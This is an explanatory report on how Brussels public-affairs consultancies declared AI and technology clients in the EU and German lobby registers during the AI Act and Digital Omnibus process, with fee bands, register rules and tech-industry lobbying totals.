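# Brussels lobbying consultancies and their AI clients during the EU AI Act

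## How lobbying consultancies work in Brussels and what they must declare

Companies, trade associations and governments pay public-affairs consultancies to follow, explain and influence policy. In Brussels, these consultancies work on European Union laws, including, since 2021, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AI developers and large technology companies also lobby through their own staff and through trade associations. A consultancy registered in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbyists, must name each client and give a range for what that client paid.

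### What a consultancy sells

A new EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, each settle their own version and then negotiate a common text in three-way talks with the Commission (trilogues). Consultancies sell services at every stage. They track drafts and committee calendars, work out how a changed clause would affect the client and which politicians support it, and write position papers and proposed amendments. They arrange meetings with officials and members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They also look for other companies or associations that want the same change, so that the client is not the only one asking for it.

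A technology company with its own Brussels office could do much of this itself. It still hires consultancies partly because the work comes in bursts. *The 2026/27 BestinBrussels Guide*, an annual trade directory (Dober and Kurop, 2026), describes the recent fight over the AI Act as one of tightly focused campaigns and coalitions across sectors. A company can hire a team for such a campaign without keeping it on the payroll afterwards. Companies also hire consultants for their contacts. The guide reports that commissioners and MEPs have grown warier of lobbyists, that meetings once held with a commissioner now go to a head of unit, especially for controversial sectors, and that American companies find appointments harder to get. This makes a consultant who already knows the official more valuable. One consultancy partner in the guide says clients want "senior-level counsel that can filter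 out the noise".

That is close to a sales pitch, and the guide's publisher is an executive-search firm with an interest in the sector's reputation. But the guide also reports that many traditional public-affairs budgets in Brussels are shrinking, that software now does much of the monitoring, research and drafting, and that the larger sums increasingly go to corporate reputation, competition cases and company deals. Critics give a different reason for hiring outsiders. *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a briefing for MEPs from the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, warns that the largest technology companies use lobby firms, consultancies, trade associations and think tanks to amplify their message. Both explanations can be true, since a consultancy can supply advice that the client lacks as well as an extra voice for a position the client already holds.

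### The AI Act from proposal to amendment

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, negotiators from the Council and the Parliament reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models that was not in the Commission's proposal. These models can do many different tasks, and they include the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chapter gave their developers a direct stake in a law that had begun with rules for particular uses of AI.

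Lobbying continued after the Act was adopted because the chapter left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which is voluntary guidance on how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out a process of four working groups under independent chairs, with a final text due in April 2025. The Commission did not receive the text until 10 July 2025. The rules applied from 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement would start a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

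In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on cookies and the Data Act, and presented the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council and the Parliament struck a deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product.

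The part on data and privacy is still undecided. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The trilogues can then start. The outcome matters a good deal to AI developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's version would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, if they can show a "legitimate interest". Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that version.

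### The register and its reach

The Transparency Register is based on the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission concluded under Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It took effect on 1 July 2021 and replaced a 2014 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission. The agreement binds the three institutions but places no general legal duty on lobbyists to register. Each institution decides which activities to close to unregistered lobbyists, a principle officially called "conditionality". A management board of the three institutions' secretaries-general oversees the register, and a joint secretariat of their transparency units runs it day to day, with both bodies deciding by consensus.

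The value of registering therefore depends on what access requires it. Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. Since December 2024, the same rule has applied to more than 1,400 Commission officials, according to Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, an analysis from the campaign group Transparency International EU. In the Parliament, lobbyists must register to get a long-term access pass or speak at committee hearings, but MEPs may still meet those who have not registered. Kergueno counted 17,269 registrants in April 2026, of which 4,112 had joined in 2025, and attributes the jump largely to the tighter access rules. Some of the growth in declared lobbying since 2024 therefore reflects lobbying that previously went undeclared.

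The agreement defines lobbying broadly, as any activity that aims to influence EU policy, law or decisions. This includes position papers, draft amendments, opinion polls, open letters and research as well as meetings. Monitoring on its own can count when a consultancy offers it as part of a wider public-affairs service. One exception that matters a great deal for AI is advice that helps a client comply with existing law. A law firm or consultancy that explained the AI Act's duties to a developer in 2025 did not have to declare that work, but it would have had to name the developer as a client if it had tried to change those duties on the developer's behalf.

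### What each side enters

The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* explain a registration form with fifteen headings. Early in the form, registrants state whose interests they represent, which determines most of the rest of the form. A company registers as promoting its own interests and declares costs, while a consultancy registers as an intermediary, the register's word for anyone who lobbies on behalf of clients, and declares revenue.

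| Field | Consultancy | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Files lobbied on | EU laws and policies, listed again for each client | EU laws and policies, listed once |
| Staff | People and full-time equivalents for the whole firm | People and full-time equivalents for the company's EU lobbying |
| Money, closed financial year | A band of revenue for each client; the register adds these up | A band for all EU lobbying costs, and a band for each intermediary |
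| Current financial year | Names of new clients, without amounts | Names of current intermediaries, without amounts |
| Memberships | Associations and networks it belongs to | The same, including trade associations |

A consultancy has to give every client's full name. The Secretariat rejects acronyms and catch-all labels such as "other small clients". The consultancy also lists the files on which it lobbied for each client, and it should give the title of a specific law rather than a general field such as "environment". This link between client, file and money is the most informative part of the register, but a client may have several files listed and only one amount, so readers can't tell how much of the fee went on the AI Act.

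Consultancies declare what each client paid them in bands. The lowest are under €10,000, €10,000–24,999, €25,000–49,999, €50,000–99,999 and €100,000–199,999. The bands then rise in steps of €100,000 to an open top band of €1 million or more. Totals are therefore imprecise. Ten clients in the €100,000–199,999 band, for example, have together paid between €1 million and just under €2 million. Companies declare their overall lobbying costs on a longer scale, with a top band of €10 million or more.

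Staff numbers appear both as a headcount and as full-time equivalents (FTE), which count people by working time. In the guidelines' example, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying equal 1.75 FTE, based on a 40-hour week (70 ÷ 40). For actual entries, the registrant assigns each person to one of five levels, from 10% to 100% of full time. The form has no field for staff per client, so the entry for a consultancy with 30 FTE doesn't show whether two people or ten work for an AI developer among its clients. A company's headcount can also include outside consultants who work for it, so some people may be counted in both the company's figure and a consultancy's.

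Timing is the main difficulty in matching entries to the AI Act. Amounts refer to the closed financial year, the last twelve-month accounting period for which the books are complete. If a consultancy's accounts follow the calendar year and it makes its annual update each November, its November 2023 entry, from the last weeks of the negotiations, would show what clients paid in 2022. Fees from 2023 might not appear until November 2024, when the Act was already in force. A client that signed up in mid-2023 would be listed during the talks by name only. Registrants should report changes within three months, and the EU's open data portal keeps earlier declarations, so a reader can reconstruct the sequence by comparing several declarations, but not from a single entry.

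### One contract, two entries

If an AI developer paid a consultancy €150,000 in 2024 to lobby on the Act, both would declare it after closing their books. The consultancy would list the developer as a client in the €100,000–199,999 band, with the AI Act as the file. The developer would list the consultancy as an intermediary in the same band. It would also include the €150,000 in its own lobbying total, along with salaries, office costs, events and a share of its trade association fees.

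The same money therefore appears in the register more than once, as revenue in the consultancy's entry and as spending in the client's. The guidelines accept this "double counting" to avoid understating what lobbying costs, so adding consultancies' revenue to companies' spending would overstate the size of the market. The two entries can also be checked against each other. The register's code of conduct requires both parties to a contract to register and publish the details, so if a developer's entry names a consultancy that does not list the developer in return, the omission needs an explanation.

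A mismatch between a consultancy's figures and its client's is not necessarily a breach of the rules. The two may have different financial years, or may have updated their entries months apart. They may also disagree about how much of a mixed contract was lobbying rather than, for example, legal advice. Until 5 June 2025, registrants also typed the other party's name freely, so differences in spelling made entries harder to match. They must now pick the name from the list of registered organisations, and the register's software automatically compares the two sets of figures. The EU Transparency Register's *NEW* (2025) presents this change as a way to spot inconsistencies. Entries from the years when the institutions negotiated the AI Act had no such check.

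### When an entry is wrong

Registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their own data. The Secretariat screens applications before it publishes them, monitors entries afterwards and may ask for supporting documents. If it has reason to think an entry is inaccurate, it can request a correction and suspend the entry in the meantime, and it can remove a registrant that will not cooperate. A registrant that misses its annual update faces automatic suspension, then removal after two weeks.

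Anyone may also file a complaint, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant has 20 working days to reply. If the complaint is mainly about incomplete or misleading information, correcting it within those 20 days closes the case and the registrant stays on the register. The Secretariat removes the entry if it considers a warning too mild or if the registrant does not correct the breach. In serious cases it can also bar the organisation from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the decision. The organisation can ask the management board to review such a ban, and then go to the Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman.

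The European Union agreement provides for no fines. A consultancy can lose access to the Commission, which is serious for a firm that sells meetings, but one that omits a client and adds it promptly after a complaint faces no penalty. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether outsiders notice the omission.

Corporate Europe Observatory, based in Brussels, and LobbyControl, based in Cologne, do this kind of checking and together run LobbyFacts, a database of dated copies of register entries. Both groups campaign for stricter lobbying rules and against the political influence of the largest technology companies. LobbyControl names the Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation, as a supporter. The two groups take a side in the dispute over lobbying that they research, but the client lists and amounts in LobbyFacts are the lobbyists' own declarations.

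## Which consultancies declared AI companies as clients

Kreab declared Google as a client on the AI Act in 2023, and Rud Pedersen listed Microsoft in 2024 without stating what the work was about. Three more consultancies declared AI clients in Germany's lobby register, the Lobbyregister. Global Counsel's German company worked for OpenAI, Teneo's for LinkedIn, Cohere and Wayve, and Flint's for Mozilla. Neither Anthropic nor Mistral is among the confirmed clients.

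| Consultancy | Client | Fee and period | Declared subject | Register and date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreab | Google | €50,000–99,999, 2023 | AI Act, European Media Freedom Act | EU, 8 November 2024 |
| Kreab | Amazon | €400,000–499,999, 2023 | 22 files, none of them on AI | EU, 8 November 2024 |
| Kreab | SAS Institute | €50,000–99,999, 2023 | AI Act and seven other files | EU, 8 November 2024 |
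| Rud Pedersen | Microsoft | No amount, current client | None given | EU, 26 April 2024 |
| GC Germany (Global Counsel) | OpenAI Ireland | €1–50,000, June–December 2024 | AI Act in German law | Germany, 6 November 2025 |
| Teneo Germany | LinkedIn (owned by Microsoft) | €100,001–150,000, 2025 | AI Act | Germany, 24 June 2026 |
| Teneo Germany | Cohere | €100,001–150,000, 2025 | Business expansion, no specific law | Germany, 24 June 2026 |
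| Teneo Germany | Wayve | €150,001–200,000, 2025 | Rules for automated driving | Germany, 24 June 2026 |
| Flint Germany | Mozilla Foundation | €1–50,000, March–December 2025 | "Trustworthy AI", no specific law | Germany, 2 April 2026 |

The table does not cover the EU register entries of Teneo, Flint, Global Counsel or FleishmanHillard, or anything on Avisa Partners. A consultancy may therefore have AI clients that the table does not list.

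### Google, Amazon and companies that use AI

Kreab, which has its head office in Stockholm and a Brussels office on the Rond-Point Schuman, declared Google as a client for 2023, the year negotiators reached their political agreement on the AI Act. LobbyFacts' *Kreab Worldwide* (2024), a copy of Kreab's EU entry from November 2024, lists fees for that year but does not name the firm's owner. Google paid Kreab less than €100,000 for work on the AI Act, and possibly much less, because its fee also covered the European Media Freedom Act, which protects media independence. Kreab did not list Google as a client for the current year, which suggests that the contract had ended by the time Kreab updated its entry.

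Amazon paid Kreab at least four times as much. The files declared for it range from instant payments and the digital euro to lorry emissions, toy safety and detergents, but do not include AI. The closest is the Product Liability Directive, which the EU was then revising to cover software, including AI. Most of Kreab's income from large technology companies was therefore not for AI lobbying. Amazon did have reasons to care about the AI Act, since it develops AI models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud business. It may have lobbied on the Act through its own staff, a trade association or another consultancy.

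Kreab also declared AI as a file for several companies that do not build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models:

- Scania, the Swedish lorry maker, was Kreab's largest client, at €600,000–699,999. "Artificial Intelligence" is one of about 30 files, most of them on transport, energy and emissions.
- Klarna, the Swedish payments and credit company, paid €100,000–199,999. Its list includes AI next to consumer credit, instant payments and money laundering.
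- Atlas Copco, which makes industrial equipment, paid €50,000–99,999. The AI Act appears in a long list with the machinery rules and the Cyber Resilience Act.
- Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, paid less than €10,000 for work on two files, the AI Act and a regulation on digital resilience in finance.

SAS Institute, which sells data-analysis software, falls between these companies and Google because it supplies AI tools but is not known for general-purpose models. Its declared files include the AI Act, the Data Act and GDPR enforcement.

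These companies had their own reasons to follow the AI Act, because it regulates particular uses of AI as well as general-purpose models. For example, its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which matters to a lender like Klarna. The entry does not show what any of these clients asked for.

The fees are a poor guide to how much each client cared about AI. Scania paid Kreab at least six times as much as Google did, but if Kreab had divided its work evenly among the declared files, AI would have accounted for roughly €20,000 of Scania's fee and €25,000 to €50,000 of Google's. The even split is an assumption, and the true shares could be very different.

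### Microsoft and a meeting on the AI Act

Rud Pedersen's Brussels firm belongs to Rud Pedersen Group, a consultancy with offices across Europe. An April 2024 copy of LobbyFacts' *Rud Pedersen Public Affairs Brussels* lists Microsoft as a current client but not among the clients for 2022, the year its fees cover, so the work probably began in 2023 or early 2024. The list of current clients gives only names. Rud Pedersen named the AI Act and the proposed AI liability directive among its main files, but nothing connects either of them to Microsoft.

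The same copy includes the Commission's records of high-level meetings. On 18 March 2024 Rud Pedersen met Werner Stengg, a member of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager's cabinet, in Brussels. The recorded subject was "implementation of AI Act". Negotiators had settled the text three months earlier and the Council was about to approve it, so the meeting seems more likely to have been about applying the Act than changing it.

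The entry does not show which client the meeting was for. Microsoft is an obvious candidate, but Rud Pedersen had several other clients with an interest in AI rules. News Corp, the publisher, was still a client and had paid the firm €50,000–99,999 in 2022 for work on files that included the AI Act. The current list also includes SAS Institute, the image library Shutterstock and an alliance of cultural and creative industries. KMD, a Danish IT company, had paid less than €10,000 for work on AI in 2022 but was no longer listed. A consultancy may also request a meeting to gather information without a single client in mind.

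The information may also be out of date. The copy is from April 2024, but its latest fees are from a year that ended 16 months earlier. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, points out that LobbyFacts copies the EU register every day, while lobbyists often update their entries only once a year. "Current client" therefore means a client at Rud Pedersen's last update, so Microsoft may or may not have been one on the day of the meeting.

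Kreab's meeting records have the same problem. In April 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the Act, Kreab met Stengg and a colleague. The recorded subject was "Presentation of the Group, Artificial Intelligence, PayTech", which does not name the group.

### OpenAI's consultancy in Berlin

The German register covers lobbying of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and of the federal government. It is more detailed than the EU register in some ways. Consultancies describe each contract, name the people who work on it, and report their fees in bands of €50,000.

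GC Germany GmbH joined the Lobbyregister on 2 October 2024. In its entry from that November, *GC Germany GmbH* (2024), the company describes itself as part of Global Counsel, an international political consultancy, and uses Global Counsel's web and email addresses. OpenAI Ireland was already a client of GC Germany.

GC Germany's contract with OpenAI concerned how Germany would put the AI Act into national law. In the Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025), GC Germany gives the client's aim as innovative and competitive AI regulation "in Germany and Europe", but the people it contacted were all members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry officials in Berlin. Persuading a ministry there can affect the EU's position because Germany has a large vote in the Council, but the contract description mentions no contact with the EU institutions.

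The Lobbyregister's *GC Germany GmbH* (2025) lists OpenAI's fee as at most €50,000 for June to December 2024. The Council had given the Act its final approval in May 2024, so the contract covers the period when the Act took effect and does not show whether OpenAI used consultants while the institutions negotiated the text.

OpenAI's entry in the German Lobbyregister conflicts with GC Germany's. In *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025), the version dated 2 December 2025, the company states that it carries out its lobbying itself. GC Germany listed the OpenAI contract on 6 November 2025 and still listed it in the version of its entry dated 16 January 2026.

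OpenAI named four lobbyists, one of whom, Philipp Mühl, shares a name with one of the two GC Germany consultants on the OpenAI contract. OpenAI and GC Germany also describe their aim on the AI Act in almost the same words. OpenAI appears to have listed an outside consultant as part of its own team and left out his firm.

Another possible innocent explanation is that GC Germany left an expired contract in its entry, since the only fee it declared was for 2024 and its last annual update was in April 2025. OpenAI declared total lobbying costs in Germany of €10,001–20,000 for 2024, which could include a fee at the lower end of GC Germany's band. The zero contracts shown in OpenAI's entry are not evidence that it had no consultants, because that field is for lobbying on behalf of others.

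Both entries changed in 2026. The 24 February version of GC Germany's Lobbyregister entry no longer included the OpenAI contract, Global Counsel's web address or the statement that GC Germany was part of Global Counsel. It still gave a Global Counsel email address, and it listed four lobbyists, down from twelve. The final version records GC Germany as a former lobbyist since 10 July. This shows that the German company stopped lobbying, but not what happened to Global Counsel in Brussels or elsewhere.

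OpenAI states in its August entry in Germany's Lobbyregister, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), that it lobbies both directly and through third parties, which it does not name. Its declared lobbying costs in Germany rose to €180,001–190,000 for 2025, at least nine times the 2024 figure, while its lobbying staff grew only from 0.20 to 0.25 full-time equivalents. Consultants' fees could account for part of the increase, but so could events or other costs.

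Mistral, the French model developer, made a similar statement when it joined the German register on 11 August 2026. According to the Lobbyregister's *Mistral* (2026), the company lobbies both directly and through third parties, and wants Germany to apply the AI Act with little bureaucracy. Mistral names no consultancy either. To find out which firms OpenAI and Mistral now use in Germany, a reader would have to check the consultancies' own entries.

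### Other AI clients declared in Germany

Teneo, a global advisory firm for chief executives, wholly owns its Brussels office, which is still in business. Its profile in the trade directory Best in Brussels, *About Teneo* (2026), names no clients and refers readers to the EU register.

Teneo's German company states in the Lobbyregister's *Teneo Germany* (2026) that its contract with LinkedIn covers the AI Act both "in Brussels" and in Germany. It is the only German contract in the table whose description expressly includes work on the EU process. The aim is to get clear definitions of which systems the Act covers, especially in the high-risk category. That category includes AI for recruiting and selecting staff, a central part of LinkedIn's business. Teneo declared the same fee band for a second LinkedIn contract, on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

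Teneo first registered the AI Act as a project on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force. The Lobbyregister's *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2026), dated 26 August, still lists the project as current. The project therefore spans the months when the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, although Teneo's description does not mention that package. The client is LinkedIn's German company, and the contract is not evidence that Teneo lobbied on Microsoft's behalf for rules on general-purpose models.

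Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, paid Teneo a fee in the same band to help it expand its business in Germany. The declared topics include data protection, copyright, cybersecurity and defence, but the declaration lists no specific law, so the contract does not count as declared AI Act lobbying. Wayve, a British company that develops AI for self-driving cars, wanted changes to the rules for automated driving.

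Flint Germany registered in May 2025 and uses Flint Global's web address. The Lobbyregister's *Flint Germany GmbH* (2026), updated in April, lists the company as active but does not name an owner. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hired Flint Germany to present Mozilla to policymakers as a partner on "Trustworthy AI". Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, had a similar contract on AI but paid nothing in 2025. Flint Germany did not declare OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google or Microsoft as clients. Like the other German entries, this one covers only lobbying in Germany, so Flint's clients in Brussels may be different.

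### FleishmanHillard's published client list

Some consultancies also advertise their clients. FleishmanHillard, owned by the American group Omnicom, has one of the larger public-affairs teams in Brussels. Best in Brussels' *About FleishmanHillard* (2026) lists 21 key clients, including Cisco, Opera and Stripe, but no leading developer of general-purpose models. The list in Best in Brussels (2025) was the same except that it had Value of Beauty instead of L'Oréal.

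A published list like this is weak evidence because the firm chooses the names to attract business, and the list gives no dates, fees or legislative files. A client that does not want to be associated with lobbying can ask to be left off the list, but not out of the EU register if the firm lobbies for it.

FleishmanHillard's Brussels company is also in Germany's Lobbyregister. Its September entry, *FleishmanHillard EU* (2026), lists two clients, a partnership that promotes American liquefied natural gas and Stripe, for work on carbon removal. Neither contract concerns AI. But FleishmanHillard explains in the entry that its Brussels office works in Germany only from time to time, and a contract to lobby the Commission or the Parliament would not have to appear there. It is therefore unclear whether the firm has worked for an AI developer in Brussels.

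### When two entries disagree

Google should have named Kreab as an intermediary for 2023 in its own EU entry, and Microsoft should have named Rud Pedersen for the period of its contract. Anyone checking these declarations has to compare entries that cover the same period. If Google's entry already covered its 2024 accounts, for instance, it could correctly omit Kreab, because Kreab no longer listed Google as a client that year.

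Rud Pedersen's accounts follow the calendar year, while Microsoft's run from July to June. If Microsoft also uses its July-to-June year in the register, a contract that ran from March to October 2023 would fall into one financial year for Rud Pedersen and two for Microsoft, so they could correctly declare different fee bands.

Searches by company name can also miss clients. Rud Pedersen's current client list contains "sas insitute", which a search for the correct spelling would not find, and Kreab spells the investment firm Elliott two ways in the same entry. Contracts with subsidiaries are easy to overlook too, since a search for Microsoft would not find LinkedIn Germany GmbH.

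A disagreement is more serious when the client and the consultancy have both updated their entries for the same period and only one declares the contract. The OpenAI case comes close to this, but GC Germany never declared a fee for 2025, the year the two entries conflict. Without that figure, it is unclear whether OpenAI left out a consultancy that was still working for it or GC Germany was slow to delete a former client.

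## How much was spent and how many lobbyists were employed

As of October 2025, the digital industry declared a total of €151 million a year in EU lobbying spending in the Transparency Register, up from €97 million in 2021. This includes just over €9 million a year that the largest technology companies paid to consultancies. Neither sum is specific to AI, because companies declare one amount for all their EU lobbying.

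### The digital industry's totals

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the industry's declarations three times. The first two totals are in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) and *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). The third is from an October 2025 study, which Agence Europe summarises in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

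| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared spending per year | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Ten largest spenders | €32 million | €40 million | €49 million |
| Organisations | 612 | 651 or 565 | 733 |

The groups originally reported 651 organisations for 2023, but their 2025 study puts that year's number at 565, according to a Computerworld article reposted by MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry. The increase by 2025 was therefore either 82 or 168.

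Companies declare their spending in bands rather than exact amounts. The groups counted each company at the lower limit of its band, except in the lowest band (under €10,000), which they counted as €5,000, according to a German news article, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. A company that spent €190,000 therefore counts as €100,000, so €151 million is a cautious estimate of the declared spending.

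These totals also cover a much broader industry than AI. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* lists the ten largest spenders as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, the trade association DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. Several mainly make chips or run phone networks. The top ten accounted for about a third of the total in all three years, so the combined declared spending of smaller organisations grew about as fast as that of the largest ones.

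The tighter access rules of December 2024 may explain part of that growth, as the 2025 study mentions, but they do not explain the increases by the biggest spenders, which were already registered. Amazon raised its declared budget by more than €4.2 million in two years, and Microsoft and Meta each raised theirs by more than €2 million.

The industry's lobbying staff grew from 699 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 890 in 2025, as The Brussels Times also reported in *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Declared spending per full-time lobbyist rose from about €162,000 to €170,000, so most of the extra spending came with added staff. The groups point out that the industry now has more lobbyists than the Parliament has members (720). But those lobbyists work on every digital law, and only 437 of them had passes to enter the Parliament.

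### What technology companies paid consultancies

The figure of just over €9 million covers payments to lobby firms, economic consultancies and public-relations agencies, so lobby firms received only part of it. Some of the money may also have paid for work unrelated to AI, such as an economic consultancy's study for a competition case.

The study counts payments by "Big Tech", which appears to mean Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Computerworld article, Amazon paid the most, at €2.84 million, followed by Apple at €2.3 million and Meta at €1.5 million. That leaves roughly €2.4 million or slightly more for Google and Microsoft together.

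These companies rely on outside firms to very different degrees. Amazon's payments to them equal about 40% of its total lobbying budget, which the groups put at €7 million. The share is about a third for Apple and 15% for Meta. These percentages are rough because the budgets are minimum figures. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, puts the five companies' combined lobbying spending at more than €35 million in 2025. On that basis, about a quarter went to hired firms and the rest to things like the companies' own staff, offices, events and association fees.

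If "Big Tech" means those five companies, the €9 million does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Agence Europe and Computerworld both name the three developers among the companies behind the industry's growth in Brussels, but neither gives amounts. In the top ten, the groups counted Meta at €10 million and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon at €7 million each, which leaves €18 million for the other six places. The organisation in tenth place therefore can't have counted for more than €3 million. Neither can OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, since none of them made the list, and their declarations could be far lower.

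### The 2026 table of large spenders

*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, puts technology lobbying at €73 million, less than half of the €151 million from eight months earlier. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the newer one includes only organisations that declare €1 million or more, while the earlier one also includes smaller budgets. The difference between them is not the spending of smaller organisations either, because the data are from different dates.

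The 2026 table covers all industries and uses declarations as they stood on 11 May 2026. It lists 173 companies and associations with combined budgets of €381.75 million. The first edition, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), listed 162 organisations with combined budgets of at least €343 million. Technology has the largest total of any industry in the 2026 table, but finance is close behind at €66.75 million. Technology's total comes from fewer organisations, 23 compared with 37 in finance.

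The 2026 edition also reports 49% growth since 2020, which probably overstates the trend. It compares the 173 organisations' current budgets with what they declared in 2020. Because the comparison includes organisations whose budgets have since grown past €1 million but excludes those whose budgets have fallen below it, it would tend to show growth even if the average lobbying budget had not changed.

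Amazon's declared lobbying budget has risen by €7.25 million since 2020, to €9 million, and Apple's by €6 million, to €8 million. Meta declares €10 million or more, the top band in the EU Transparency Register, so the register would not show any further rise. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Financial Times analysis from October that puts Amazon close to €10 million, Microsoft at €7 million and Google at €4.5 million.

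### What the consultancies declared

The entries of three large firms give these totals:

| Consultancy | Year | Lobbying income | Full-time equivalents | Income per full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTI Consulting | 2023 | €8.18 million | 54.5 | €150,000 |
| Kreab | 2023 | €6.035 million | 30 | €201,000 |
| Rud Pedersen | 2022 | €5.06 million | 60.1 | €84,000 |

Kreab declared more than twice as much income per lobbyist as Rud Pedersen, but the two firms' figures may not be comparable. Rud Pedersen says in its register entry, which LobbyFacts copied in April 2024, that it declares its whole consulting team because all its activities fall within the register's scope. A firm that counts only the hours its consultants spend on lobbying would declare fewer staff for the same work. Rud Pedersen's income figure is also from 2022, while its staff figure may be more recent.

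Only two of Rud Pedersen's 75 clients for 2022, News Corp and KMD, had AI among their declared files. Together they paid at most €110,000, about 2% of the firm's declared income, and News Corp's fee also covered several other laws. The firm's largest client was Bayer, which hired it mainly for work on farming, pesticides and climate policy.

The total of €5.06 million is itself partly a product of how LobbyFacts adds up the bands. Adding up Rud Pedersen's client list by hand gives the following:

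| Band | Clients | Sum of lower limits | Sum of upper limits (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €800,000–899,999 | 1 | €800,000 | €900,000 |
| €500,000–599,999 | 1 | €500,000 | €600,000 |
| €300,000–399,999 | 1 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| €200,000–299,999 | 3 | €600,000 | €900,000 |
| €100,000–199,999 | 15 | €1,500,000 | €3,000,000 |
| €50,000–99,999 | 16 | €800,000 | €1,600,000 |
| €25,000–49,999 | 12 | €300,000 | €600,000 |
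| €10,000–24,999 | 17 | €170,000 | €425,000 |
| Under €10,000 | 9 | €0 | €90,000 |
| **Total** | **75** | **€4,970,000** | **€8,515,000** |

The lower limits of the bands add up to €4.97 million. Counting each of the nine smallest clients as €10,000 adds €90,000 and gives exactly the €5.06 million on LobbyFacts. LobbyFacts therefore appears to use the lower limit for every band except the lowest, where it uses the upper limit.

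Rud Pedersen's actual lobbying income could have been as much as 68% higher than the displayed figure, which makes rankings unreliable. Kreab appears to have earned about €1 million more than Rud Pedersen, but Rud Pedersen could have earned more even if both figures were for the same year. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because if one client's fee rose from €199,000 to €201,000, the firm's displayed total would rise by €100,000.

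### Register totals and company accounts

FTI Consulting reported turnover of €34.4 million in its 2023 company accounts, about four times its lobbying income on the register. FleishmanHillard's turnover that year was €20.7 million. A consultancy's turnover includes everything it sells, and work on a company merger, a media campaign for consumers or advice on complying with the AI Act need not appear in the register. The gap therefore does not by itself show hidden lobbying. The register total is also built largely from lower limits, which widens the gap.

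To show under-reporting, a critic would need to find a contract that involved lobbying but was missing from the register. A large gap would be more suspicious at a firm like Rud Pedersen, which says all its activities fall within the register's scope.

The technology companies' €151 million in spending should already include the consultancies' €9 million in income, so adding the two would count the same fees twice. LobbyControl leaves lobby firms and law firms out of its league table for this reason.

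Some of the money paid to trade associations is probably also counted twice in the industry totals. Microsoft's declared costs should include part of its membership fee to DigitalEurope, which then spends the money on lobbying and declares it again. The published method for the 2026 table mentions no correction for this. Any double counting would partly offset the undercount from using lower limits.

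Since September 2021, organisations that register as non-commercial, including many think tanks, have declared their whole budget and main funders but not their lobbying costs. According to the Computerworld article, all five large technology companies fund the think tanks Bruegel and CEPS, but the amounts are not public.

### Errors and proposals for reform

Some entries are implausible. LobbyControl found that the European Biogas Association had declared total lobbying costs of under €100,000 for 2024, but also 12 full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to three consultancies. The food company Danone reported paying the consultancy Acumen €50,000–99,999 in 2025, but Acumen did not list Danone as a client for that year. Danone gave the same band for its entire EU lobbying budget, which was also supposed to cover a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists.

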